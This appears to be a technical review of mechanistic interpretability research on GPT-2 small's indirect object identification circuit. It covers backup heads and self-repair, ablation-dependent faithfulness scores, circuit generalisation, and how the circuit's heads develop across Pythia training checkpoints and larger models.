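Two rules for $f$, the later component's contribution, keep the output $y$ the same when $x$ is set to zero. Under erasure, $f = -x$. Under self-repair, $f$ is 0 when $x = u$ and $u$ otherwise. If $x$ starts at $u = 3$, ablating it moves $f$ from −3 to 0 under erasure and from 0 to 3 under self-repair. Because $f$ rises by 3 either way, we can't tell from the rise alone which rule the component follows.

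### Dropout

Wang and colleagues guessed that backup heads result from dropout, since training with it would favour networks with spare heads. Google DeepMind's *The Hydra Effect* tested this on a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without any form of dropout.

"The Hydra Effect" used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each prompt, the experiment replaced the output of a whole attention layer with its output on other prompts, then measured how every later layer's direct effect on the top token's logit changed. In the paper's examples, one later attention layer increased its contribution and the other attention layers hardly changed. For ablations in the middle of the network, the later layers together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

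Self-repair therefore doesn't need dropout. The researchers go further and say they have disproved the 2022 guess, but dropout could still have strengthened the backups in GPT-2 small, a different model on a different task. They conjecture that training may sometimes break components by itself and so reward backups.

Their results also show a good deal of erasure, in which MLPs lower the answer's logit. The compensation was most regular after ablations at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variance in the later layers' changes. Almost all of it came from MLPs that lowered the answer's logit less after the ablation than before.

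### Rescaling by the final normalisation

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) ablates single heads on ordinary text, in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. It defines self-repair as a head's direct effect on the right token's logit minus the drop in that logit when the head is ablated. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair was common in later layers but usually incomplete. It also varied greatly from token to token, and on some tokens the model did better without the head.

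Even heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed self-repair, although no attention head or MLP comes after them. The cause is the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ proportional to its size. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the stream smaller, so the factor falls to $S'$ and every remaining contribution grows. For a last-layer head with direct effect $\text{DE}$, the logit changes by

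$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

As an invented example, suppose the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21 rather than 0.5, even though no other component has changed its output.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on the 2% of tokens where the head matters most. They capped each token's share between 0 and 100% before averaging, and they advise reading the figure as a sign that the mechanism exists, not as a precise measurement. Their summary instead gives 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity.

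Rescaling must explain a much smaller share of the compensation for the name movers on IOI sentences. It multiplies a logit difference by $S/S'$, and Gong and colleagues measured that the three name movers supplied 2.52 of the total 2.57. Without them 0.05 is left, and multiplying that by a number close to 1 cannot produce the 2.29 that the ablated model kept. Gong and colleagues also report that the backups stood out more clearly when they froze the normalisation.

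### Neurons that erase

Rushing and Nanda also traced self-repair to neurons in the last MLP layer that normally cancel part of what a head writes. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, the net effect is 0.3. Ablating the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1, and the 0.7 difference looks like repair.

A few neurons do much of this compensation on any given token. In Llama-7B, whose MLP layers have 11,008 neurons each, the most active neuron offset at least 10% of head 30.8's direct effect in over 40% of the cases studied. The neurons involved vary with the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of tokens.

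Rushing and Nanda don't give an overall figure for the erasing neurons' share of the repair, because small changes to the setup could alter it. They suspect that roughly 40% of the layer's neurons shift slightly after an ablation, in directions that mostly cancel, so the contributions of the top few neurons can add up to more than the whole layer's repair.

### Less to suppress

Copy suppression produces the same effect in an attention head. Ablating the name movers makes the model predict "Mary" less strongly, so head 10.7 has less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair they measured on IOI sentences to this reduced suppression.

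Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) found in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that head 10.7 lowers the logit difference by 1.25 in the intact model and raises it by 0.27 after the name movers are ablated. Weaker suppression alone could only bring the head's effect up to zero. A head that lowers the logit of whatever name it attends to can directly raise the difference only by attending more to "John" than to "Mary", so its attention probably shifts as well.

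### Every ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that erasure explains self-repair in general. In their view, the later components always oppose the earlier one, and an ablation only stops that opposition. They test this by gradually varying how much of the signal is missing.

They start from two prompts with opposite answers, such as a true statement and a false version of it. Let $a$ be a component's activation on the prompt at hand and $a'$ its activation on the partner prompt. With the midpoint $m = (a + a')/2$ and the contrast $\Delta = a' - a$, setting the activation to a value $v$ amounts to a dose

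$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

The dose is +1 in the intact model and −1 when the component takes the value it has on the partner prompt. At the midpoint the dose is 0, and the component no longer distinguishes the two prompts. If the activations are $a = 6$ on the prompt and $a' = 2$ on its partner, the midpoint is $m = 4$ and the difference is $\Delta = -4$. Mean ablation with an average of 5 then gives a dose of +0.5, which removes a quarter of the distance between the two activations. Zero ablation gives −2, well past a full swap. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the usual ablation methods give every prompt a different dose, which the experimenter doesn't choose.

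They then hold the first component at a dose and measure a later unit's contribution $E$ to the margin between the right and wrong answers. They do this by replacing the unit's activation with its value on the partner prompt, where the first component has the mirror-image dose, and recording how far the margin falls. A positive $E$ means the unit supports the right answer. Between doses of −1 and +1, they find that

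$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here "own" means what the unit contributes without the first component's signal. They call a unit with a negative $\gamma$ a counterweight and one with a positive $\gamma$ a relay.

One of their counterweights is a neuron in layer 38 of Google's Gemma-2-9B. The dose applies to two earlier neurons that carry about half of the model's preference for the right answer. On true statements, the fitted line is $E = -0.332 - 0.727\lambda$.

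| Dose $\lambda$ | State of the two earlier neurons | Neuron's contribution $E$ |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | intact | −1.06 |
| +0.5 | signal halved | −0.70 |
| 0 | signal removed | −0.33 |
| −0.5 | partly reversed | +0.03 |
| −1 | fully swapped | +0.40 |

On the fitted line, each half-step of dose adds the same 0.36, starting from the intact model, although comparing only the first and last rows suggests that the neuron reversed its effect. The fit is approximate, so for true and false statements together it gives −1.89 for the intact model, compared with a measured value of −2.1.

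Most of the evidence comes from one task, in which four chat models from different companies judge statements true or false. Ahmad and colleagues chose 81 later units whose weights promote or suppress words like "true" and "false". Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of the 68 were counterweights. Lines fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1 explained 65 to 91% of the variance in the results at ±0.5, depending on the model. Straight lines between neighbouring measured points predicted those results better, so the responses are slightly curved.

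In these models, the final normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the change in the units' contributions. This doesn't refute the 30% reported by Rushing and Nanda, who removed heads outright. Swapping one ordinary activation for another is less likely to shrink the residual stream than removing a head.

### The law on the IOI circuit

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-2 small, using 300 pairs of IOI sentences. The sentences in each pair differ only in which name has which role. They applied the dose to name movers 9.6 and 9.9 together and measured ten heads in layers 10 and 11, the only layers whose attention heads the change can affect. Seven of the ten heads follow the law, and all seven are counterweights.

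The slope of head 10.7 is −0.89, more than twice the size of the other six combined, so on this circuit the law mostly confirms copy suppression. The weights also support this. Across the ten heads, the size of the slope correlated with how strongly the name movers' output feeds into the head's query (rank correlation 0.82), but not with how strongly it feeds into the key or value.

The other negative head, 11.10, had a curved response that became nearly straight when the researchers applied the dose to head 10.7 as well, so 11.10 seems to receive much of the name movers' signal through 10.7. Two backup heads, 10.1 and 10.6, had slopes too small to distinguish from zero.

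Ahmad and colleagues label five of the seven heads backup name movers, but one of the five, 11.6, is not among the eight backups that Wang and colleagues published. The law is therefore established for four of those eight. Of the other four, 10.1 and 10.6 are the flat heads, and the dose cannot reach 9.0 and 9.7.

### Interaction effects in patching

An interaction effect is the part of a component's measured importance that depends on the state of the rest of the model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues derive it from the two directions of activation patching. Let $Y(\cdot)$ be the logit difference, $a$ the intact prompt and $a'$ the corrupted one, and let $M$ be the patched head's output. Then

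$$\underbrace{Y(a) - Y(a, M(a'))}_{\text{corrupt the head}} = \underbrace{Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a')}_{\text{restore the head}} + \text{INT}$$

If every effect added up, INT would be zero and both experiments would give the same number. But restoring name mover 9.9 in a corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.575, while corrupting it in an intact run lowers the logit difference by only 0.294, so INT is −2.281. Head 9.9 is the strongest name mover in the model, but it falls from 1st place to 12th when heads are ranked by the effect of corrupting them in an intact run.

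The interaction between two heads is the change in one head's effect when the other is removed. A slope in the dose law measures the same change but also uses intermediate doses. The next table compares the slopes from Ahmad and colleagues with the change in each head's effect that Vaidyanathan and colleagues found after ablating all three name movers on 1,000 pairs of sentences.

| Head | Slope $\gamma$ when 9.6 and 9.9 vary | Change in effect after ablating all name movers |
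|---|---|---|
| 10.7 (negative) | −0.886 | +1.52 (from −1.25 to +0.27) |
| 11.2 | −0.127 | +0.60 (from −0.36 to +0.24) |
| 10.2 | −0.084 | +0.26 (from +0.05 to +0.31) |
| 11.9 | −0.018 | +0.07 |
| 10.10 | −0.018 | at most 0.02 either way |
| 10.6 | −0.012, not distinguishable from 0 | +0.10 |
| 10.1 | −0.004, not distinguishable from 0 | at most 0.02 either way |
| 9.0 | out of reach | at most 0.02 either way |

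The two experiments agree on the three heads that change most. They also agree that 10.1 hardly changes, and the same is nearly true of 10.10. These two heads and 9.0 copy the indirect object's name in the intact model and continue to do so with about the same effect after the name movers are ablated, so "backup" is a misleading name for them.

The changes after ablation are about 1.7 times the slope for head 10.7 and 3 to 5 times the slope for heads 10.2 and 11.2. Part of the gap may come from the third name mover, 10.0, which Ahmad and colleagues left free to respond. The choice of prompts probably matters too. Vaidyanathan and colleagues corrupted their sentences with three unrelated names, and found that interactions almost vanish when the corrupted sentence only swaps the two names, as in the dose experiment.

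Responses to an ablation can also make the model's prediction worse. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the heads outside the published circuit lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is also ablated. This means those heads normally help the model, but push it towards the wrong name when the circuit is ablated.

### Where the two views predict different things

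Gong and colleagues describe the backups as dormant heads that become active when the name movers fail. Their conditional co-ablation method looks for heads whose effect grows after the name movers are removed, but the effect would also grow if the backups were counterweights. Their strongest causal test doesn't separate the two views either. The model did worse when the backups were frozen at their outputs from the intact model, but freezing a counterweight would also prevent its release.

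A backup head can also fit the dose law while having no effect in the intact model. In the constructed example that Gong and colleagues use for their proof, the backup contributes $(1-q)w$, where $w$ is the push towards the right answer and $q$ is 1 with the name movers present and 0 without them. If $q$ is the dose, this is a straight line with own $= w$ and $\gamma = -w$. The two terms cancel at $q = 1$, so the backup has no measurable effect in the intact model even though its slope is as steep as it can be.

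The two views imply different results when only part of the name movers' signal is removed. Suppose a backup head contributes 0 in the intact model and 1 after the whole signal is gone. Under the dose law, it should contribute 0.5 when half the signal is gone. If it switches on only when the name movers fail, it should still contribute almost nothing at that point. Ahmad and colleagues say this second pattern would refute their account, and they accept that their work does not rule it out elsewhere.

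The IOI measurements at half doses lie close to the fitted lines, but for most backups this is a weak test. The response of a head like 10.10 is so small that a sudden switch and a linear response would look much alike. The half doses also lie between the fitted points, so the close fit shows that the response is smooth but not that it is linear. The response flattens beyond a full swap. On 40% of sentence pairs, mean ablation sets head 9.6 to a dose outside the fitted range, which the law does not cover.

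Another limitation of the dose experiment is that it varies only what differs between the two prompts. Anything the name movers write on both, such as a general sign that some name has been copied, stays in place at every dose, so a backup head that becomes active only when that sign disappears would show no change. Rushing and Nanda propose a mechanism of this kind, in which many heads can do the same job and the earliest one to do it also signals that the job is done. They found that backup heads start copying names when they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read. But this substitution removes everything the layers in between wrote, so it doesn't isolate the signal that normally suppresses the backups.

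Head 10.6 is the best candidate for a backup of this kind, because its slope is flat in the dose experiment but its effect grows by 0.10 after the full ablation. But the evidence is thin. With a different reference, Ahmad and colleagues found reliable slopes for all ten heads, including 10.6. When they refitted the lines without the intact model's measurements, two of the ten heads lost their reliable slopes, and head 8.10, which the dose cannot reach, gained one. Scaling down the whole output of all three name movers in small steps would test the two views directly, because it would also remove what the name movers write on both prompts.

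## Does the explanation hold when the sentences change?

GPT-2 small keeps using the same heads when the sentences change, but the circuit's three-step rule (find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, output the other) no longer predicts its answers. In all 15 of Wang and colleagues' templates, "and" joins the two names, the subject's name occurs twice, and the indirect object's name occurs once before the blank, so a model that tracks who is giving would give the same answers as one that only counts repetitions.

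### Repeating the right name

Wang and colleagues ran the first test themselves. They inserted a short sentence about the indirect object, such as "Mary had a good day", between the opening clause and the main clause, so that both names occur twice. As a control, they inserted the same kind of sentence about the subject.

| Inserted sentence | Logit difference | Probability of the right name | Model prefers the wrong name |
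|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| about the subject | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| about the indirect object | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

A third mention of "John" does not hurt the model's performance, so the extra sentence alone is not the problem. A second mention of "Mary" does hurt it, as expected if the circuit detects repetition. But both names are now repeated, so a model that simply discarded repeated names would have none left to choose, and GPT-2 small still prefers the right name in more than three quarters of these sentences. Wang and colleagues noticed that the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" as well as to the second "John" (S2), but did not investigate why. They also acknowledge that someone could have found such sentences without knowing the circuit.

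The position of the extra mention matters. In an informal experiment from August 2026, John and Mary go to either "Mary Park" or the neutrally named "Cedar Park". Across 128 matched pairs of sentences, repeating Mary's name lowered the logit difference by only 0.23 on average. The model ranked the right name above the wrong one in 94.5% of the "Mary Park" sentences and 95.4% of the "Cedar Park" sentences.

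The duplicate token heads still responded to the repetition. At the "Mary" of "Mary Park", they put 0.53 to 0.57 of their attention on the first "Mary", but almost none when a neutral word replaced the "Mary" of "Mary Park". However, the S-inhibition heads mostly kept attending to S2, and the name movers mostly kept attending to the right name. This suggests that a repeated name loses the name movers' attention only if the S-inhibition heads read from the position where the repetition occurs. The experiment can't confirm this because it recorded attention without patching anything. Wang and colleagues say they do not understand the attention patterns of the S-inhibition heads.

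### Sentences the three-step rule cannot solve

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested both the circuit and the model on sentences of this kind. Their "DoubleIO" sentences add "Mary was happy" after the opening clause, and their "TripleIO" sentences add another sentence about Mary, so her name occurs three times. They compared the published 26-head circuit with the full model on 200 sentences of each type.

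| Sentences | Full model's logit difference | Published circuit | Circuit with added connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 3.48 | 3.12 | |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The published circuit outperforms the model it is supposed to explain by a factor of 2.6 on TripleIO. Nainani and colleagues trace this to the way researchers test a circuit, and call the effect "S2 hacking". The circuit includes the duplicate token and induction heads only at S2, so the test replaces their output at the second "Mary" with an average. The ablated model therefore keeps the information that "John" is repeated but loses the information that "Mary" is. As a result, the S-inhibition heads suppress only the name at S2, which is always the wrong answer.

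In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to the second "Mary" and the second "John", but in the ablated model it attends more than twice as much to "John". Duplicate token head 3.0 and induction heads 5.5 and 5.9 change in the same way. S-inhibition heads 7.3 and 7.9 attend mostly to "John" even in the full model, which probably explains why the model still tends to get the answer right.

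Nainani and colleagues then restored some of the missing connections. For DoubleIO they added ten, from the second "Mary" to the three duplicate token heads and the two previous token heads. For TripleIO they added ten more from the third "Mary". The circuit's logit difference fell to about 77% of the model's on DoubleIO and 79% on TripleIO, because the circuit now also partly suppresses the right name, as the model does.

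The new circuits keep all 26 heads and all 110 connections of the original. Part of that overlap follows from the procedure, which began with the old circuit and added to it. Nainani and colleagues found better evidence for reuse by repeating the path-patching search on the new sentences. The same name movers and S-inhibition heads had the largest effects, and no other head had a large enough direct effect to count as a new name mover.

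It is less clear how the model decides which repeated name to suppress. Both the model and the extended circuit do better when the indirect object comes first in the sentence. Nainani and colleagues attribute this to previous token head 2.2, which attends mostly to whichever name came first. But if head 2.2 favours the indirect object when it comes first, the circuit should detect that name's repetition more strongly and suppress it more, which would make the model worse on those sentences.

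### How the score depends on the ablation

S2 hacking is one case of a wider problem. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) kept the IOI circuit the same and varied how they measured its faithfulness. Wang and colleagues had reported a faithfulness of 87%.

| Change in the measurement | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| ablate connections between heads, not whole heads | higher |
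| replace outputs with those from one other sentence, not an average | lower |
| ablate at every token position, not only at specified ones | lower |
| average over more three-name sentences | higher |
| use only sentences that name the subject first | higher |
| take a percentage for each sentence, then average | higher |

Wang and colleagues describe their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. Miller and colleagues ablated the connections instead and kept track of token positions. This test most closely matches the original description, and it gave a median score well over 100%, which means the circuit gives the right name a larger advantage than the full model does.

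The result in the last row of the table depends on whether one averages before or after dividing. If the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2, dividing the averages gives 2.5/2.5, or 100%, while averaging the two percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 137.5%. When the model barely prefers either name, the denominator is close to zero, which probably explains why some single sentences scored tens of thousands of percent. Even without these outliers, the scores vary widely, with an interquartile range of up to 50 percentage points, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

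The score depends on the size of the averaging set. According to a post about the same work, *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, averages over about four sentences reproduce the 87%, and larger sets give higher scores. The proposed reason is that an average over a few sentences still contains traces of particular names, which push the model towards particular wrong answers.

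*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) scored the same 26 heads on a scale where 0 is the fully ablated model and 1 is the intact one. The heads scored 0.96 with mean ablation, 0.64 with resample ablation, and 0.91 when the researchers trained the replacement values to keep the output close to the model's. Seth and colleagues' circuits for different models had nearly identical patching scores, but their zero-ablation scores on IOI ranged from 0.24 in Gemma-2-2B to 1.00 in Phi-2.

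Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation method helps define the task, and they don't conclude that one method is right. Their example is a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. One of its connections carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection counts as part of the circuit. Resample ablation replaces it with identical information from another input, so the connection appears unnecessary. For IOI, the choice determines whether the circuit has to include the parts of the model that lead it to predict a name at all. A score of 87% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which method produced it.

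### One circuit or several

Wang and colleagues averaged over all their templates and both name orders, which assumes that the model handles them the same way. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested this assumption in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They wrote seven versions of the IOI task that keep its logic but change its form, for example by using the passive, adding a third person, or replacing names with single letters. They searched for a separate circuit for each version with EAP-IG, one of the automatic methods described earlier, using 600 prompts and keeping the top 5% of connections. Then they ran each circuit on other versions.

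For GPT-2 small, they compared seven pairs of versions. In six pairs, only one of the two circuits worked on the other's sentences, and in the remaining pair neither did. When only one circuit works on the other's sentences, it may contain the other's mechanism along with something extra, or the two mechanisms may partly overlap.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the complete reuse of heads that Nainani and colleagues reported, because the two studies count different things. Two circuits can contain the same heads but connect them differently. Across the tasks and models that Rai and colleagues tested, circuits that failed to transfer in both directions still shared a median of 45% of their connections. Their test also treats only a lower score as a failure, so a circuit that outperforms the model, as the published one does on DoubleIO, would count as a successful transfer.

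A circuit's average score over varied prompts can hide the fact that the model uses several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with prompts that ask which object is in which box, and searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The circuit they found scored 0.92 on the addition problems and 0.70 on the boxes, whereas a circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on the boxes. The mixed circuit was mostly the two separate circuits joined together, which was not apparent from its score. They found similar results in GPT-2 small. Using 1,000 samples of the same task in different templates, *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) concludes that the template affects which circuit a model uses. Because the number of possible templates is unlimited, it suggests that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable.

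### Why the reported success rates differ

Published and informal figures for GPT-2 small's success rate on IOI range from about 80% to 99.3%. They are based on different sentences and different definitions of success.

| Success rate | What counts as a success | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 99.3% | the right name's logit is above the wrong name's | 100,000 from the 15 templates |
| 95.4% | the same | 128 with a neutral place name, such as "Cedar Park" |
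| 79.7% | the first word the model writes is the right name | 300 from four other templates |

The first two figures use the same criterion, so the difference between them must come from the sentences. At the error rate Wang and colleagues measured, we would expect about one error in 128 sentences, but there were about six. The place names or the eight new templates may make the task harder, but the sample is too small and uses too few templates to tell which.

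The third criterion is stricter, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* shows that most of the failures under it come from sentences whose object is "the keys". The 300 sentences use eight objects, and 45 of them use the keys. The model failed on 42 of those 45 (93.3%) but on only 19 of the other 255 (7.5%). Over five random samples of sentences, the overall success rate ranged from 79.7% to 85.7%, and the failure rate on the keys ranged from 75.0% to 93.3%.

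The study first looked for the cause in a sparse autoencoder trained on the residual stream at layer 8. The feature that best separated failures from successes was one labelled "cryptographic keys", which suggested that the wrong sense of the word was interfering with the circuit. Three checks counted against this:

- Removing the feature on the 45 sentences lowered accuracy from 6.7% to 4.4%, when it should have raised it.
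- The raw residual stream predicted failures as well as the top 100 features did (an AUC of 0.929 against 0.927).
- In the other four samples, a different feature came out on top.

A simpler explanation is that "the" often follows "the keys to", as in "the keys to the house". The model could then fail the exact-match test while still ranking "Mary" well above "John", with the name mover heads working normally. The study did not test this, but comparing the two names' logits on the 45 sentences would show whether this explanation is right.

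### Where the circuit and the model disagree

Objects also matter in a worst-case test of the circuit. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso combined 1,000 IOI sentences with 1,000 altered ones and used the altered sentences to ablate everything outside the circuit. They then measured the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the model's, which averaged 5.15 and reached 14.64 in the worst case. Many of the worst cases involved a "kiss" or a "necklace", and the researchers suggest that heads outside the circuit become active when the object is romantic.

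Their data had only eight objects, and the altered sentence could differ from the original in its object and place. The circuit may therefore have received conflicting information about what John was giving. Also, the KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary, so a large value does not mean the circuit chose the wrong name.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the circuit makes the same mistakes as the model. With mean ablation, the published circuit chose the same name as the model on 99.5% of the sentences the model gets right, but on only 15.2% of those it gets wrong. On the rest of those errors, the circuit chose the correct name. With resample ablation, it reproduced 40.6% of the errors, but its agreement on the sentences the model gets right fell to 91.2%.

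Errors are rare, and the model's preference is often weak when it errs, so a small disturbance could flip the answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared errors with correct sentences on which the preference was equally weak. The gap between the two groups narrowed in some other tasks but remained on IOI. Circuits that automatic methods had fitted to the model's whole output distribution also failed to reproduce most of the errors with mean ablation. The best circuit, with 6,498 connections, reproduced 41.7% of the errors with mean ablation and 51.4% with resample ablation.

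They then searched for the missing heads. The model got 225 of 26,000 new sentences wrong. Restoring 63 combinations of a head and a token position raised the share of these errors that the circuit reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1%. Agreement on the sentences the model got right fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Restoring the same number of random combinations raised the share of reproduced errors less, as did shifting the circuit's output towards the subject's name.

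Two of the errors come from heads outside the circuit. In one, the model answers "Courtney" instead of "Sara" because these heads change the queries of the S-inhibition and name mover heads. In the other, it answers "Vanessa" instead of "Katie" because they change the keys, so a name mover attends less to "Katie" and a negative name mover attends more. Wang and colleagues traced only the name movers' queries, which is reasonable for the sentences the model gets right, but some of its mistakes come from changes to the keys.

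## Do other models, and earlier stages of training, have the same heads?

GPT-2 medium and the Pythia models have heads with the same functions as those in GPT-2 small. The name movers appear early in training, at about the time the models learn the IOI task, though a different head can later take over the copying. In newer models such as Gemma, Llama and Qwen, researchers have found components that matter for IOI but have not shown which heads copy the name.

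### GPT-2 medium

GPT-2 medium has 24 layers of 16 heads. Wang and colleagues did a preliminary analysis of it in 2022 and found that a small set of heads directly affects the logits, as in GPT-2 small. But not all of these heads attend to the two names, which suggested that the larger model does something more complex. They did not name the heads or investigate further.

Merullo and colleagues repeated the path-patching search on GPT-2 medium with 1,000 IOI sentences, and the model ranked the right name above the wrong one in all of them. They report that every component of the 2022 circuit is also active in the larger model.

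| Class | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium |
|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 15.14, 16.15, 17.4, 18.5, 19.15 and others |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 12.3, 13.4, 13.13 |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | 19.1 |

The third S-inhibition head is 13.13 in the paper's main text but 13.14 in part of its appendix. The movers are spread over at least five layers, while those in GPT-2 small are in two neighbouring layers. But in both models, the more attention a mover gives to a name, the more it raises that name's logit.

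The two findings are compatible. Merullo and colleagues looked for the known classes among the heads with the largest effects, which they could find even if other heads do something different. Two of the heads they describe depart from the GPT-2 small pattern. Head 19.1 attends only to the second mention of the subject, and S-inhibition head 12.3 lowers the logit of the name it attends to and also steers the mover heads. Wang and colleagues may have seen heads like these, but they don't give head numbers, so we can't tell.

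### The Pythia models

Both GPT-2 models come from the same developer, so their agreement is limited evidence about other models. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, studied the Pythia models, which share an architecture and training data but range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Each model has 154 checkpoints, copies saved at different stages of training. They measured IOI ability at all sizes and searched for circuits in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. They did not analyse the IOI circuit in the 70-million-parameter model because it never learns the task.

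They found each circuit with EAP-IG, keeping the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance on 70 IOI sentences. They assigned a head to a class only if ablating it lowered the logit difference and it passed a test for that class.

| Class | Test |
|---|---|
| Name mover | copy score above 10% |
| Copy suppression | more than 10% of the head's effect explained by copy suppression, on the measure McDougall and colleagues devised |
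| S-inhibition | ablating its position signal lowers the logit difference and shifts the movers' attention from the indirect object to the subject |
| Induction, duplicate token | above-average score for the matching attention pattern on repeated text |

The 10% thresholds are low. The name movers in GPT-2 small had copy scores above 95%, so a head could pass this test while copying names far less reliably. Tigges and colleagues accept that such thresholds can be arbitrary, but they applied the same ones at every checkpoint, so changes over time are easier to interpret than the labels themselves.

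They then measured how much of each step in the circuit the labelled heads account for. If $e_h$ is the effect of path patching head $h$ along one route, the score is

$$\text{share} = \frac{\sum_{h \in \text{class}} |e_h|}{\sum_{\text{all } h} |e_h|}$$

They calculated the labelled heads' share of the total absolute effect for the routes from heads to the logits, from earlier heads to the name movers, and from earlier heads to the S-inhibition heads. For example, if four heads have effects of 2, 1, −0.5 and 0.5 and only the last one has no label, the share is 3.5/4, or 87.5%.

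In the models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, heads that fit the classes generally accounted for more than 50% of each step. Name movers and copy-suppression heads together accounted for more than 70% of the direct effect on the logits. The same three-step structure therefore exists at each size, but where the share is near 50%, heads that fit none of the classes account for about half of the step.

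The Pythia circuits also differ from the one in GPT-2 small. The 160-million-parameter model uses induction heads but no duplicate token heads, while the larger models use both. Copy-suppression heads help the Pythia models predict the right answer, whereas head 10.7 in GPT-2 small makes the right answer less likely. Tigges and colleagues explain that the Pythia models already strongly predict both names when these heads act, and the heads lower the prediction of the name that occurs more often. The S-inhibition heads in Pythia steer the name movers but not the copy-suppression heads. Head 19.1 in GPT-2 medium is similar in that it helps the model and the S-inhibition heads do not steer it.

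Tigges and colleagues left the 6.9-billion- and 12-billion-parameter models out of the circuit search because including them would have taken too much compute. Elhelo and Geva partly fill this gap. Their test on the weights found name-copying heads in Pythia 12B, and removing those heads ruined the model's performance on a name-copying task, but they did not trace the IOI circuit in that model.

### When the heads appear

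Name movers appear in all the models after 2 to 8 billion of the 300 billion training tokens, during or just before the rise in IOI ability. Induction heads appear after about 2 billion tokens in most of the models. Copy-suppression heads appear over about the same period as the name movers, but how quickly they form and how strong they become vary more between models.

Tigges and colleagues did not separately track when S-inhibition heads first appeared. They measured the three shares only once every class was present, so their results don't show whether S-inhibition heads form before or after the movers. Without S-inhibition heads, a mover would copy names but with little preference for the right one, so IOI ability should appear only after both kinds of head have formed.

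Larger models do not always learn the task sooner. The models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned it fastest, while the 6.9-billion and 12-billion models learned it at about the same pace as the 160-million one. Tigges and colleagues suggest that how fast the heads form limits how fast the ability can grow. This is untested for the two largest models, which the circuit search did not include.

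The evidence about timing has two weaknesses. Between 2 and 8 billion tokens, the checkpoints are 2.1 billion tokens apart, so only about four cover this period, too few to order events closely. Tigges and colleagues also summed the name-mover scores only over heads in the circuit at each checkpoint, and they note that circuits from before a model can do the task are generally not meaningful. They might therefore have missed a head that already copied names at that stage. Computing the copy score for every head at every checkpoint would avoid this problem.

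### When a head loses its role

Head 4.6 in the 160-million-parameter model became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion, a tenth of the way through training. Other heads took over the role, and the model's IOI performance did not fall. The same happened with successor heads, which increase the probability of the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". The model's main successor head, 5.9, lost this behaviour towards the end of training, just as head 11.0 gained more of it.

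Tigges and colleagues think self-repair may help keep performance stable, but they don't identify the mechanism. Self-repair after an ablation happens with the weights fixed, whereas training changes the weights as heads swap roles. The replacement heads might already have been backups, or training might have turned them into movers once head 4.6 declined. Ablating head 4.6 in a checkpoint from before the change would help distinguish these possibilities, because existing backups should respond immediately.

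The three shares stayed roughly level while individual heads changed roles, and Tigges and colleagues conclude that the algorithm is stable even though its components are not. The shares support this only in a limited sense, because they measure how the work is divided between classes of heads and don't change when one mover replaces another of equal strength. They also can't show whether finer details persist, such as what the position signal encodes.

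To see whether the same components persist through training, Tigges and colleagues measured the Jaccard similarity between circuits at different checkpoints. This is the number of components that two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 20 components with 15 in common score 15/25, or 0.6. Similarity was generally higher and steadier in larger models, and fluctuated most in the two smallest. On a task about gendered pronouns, the circuit's components changed substantially even late in training. So a list of heads from one checkpoint may be wrong for the next, even when the description of their roles is still accurate.

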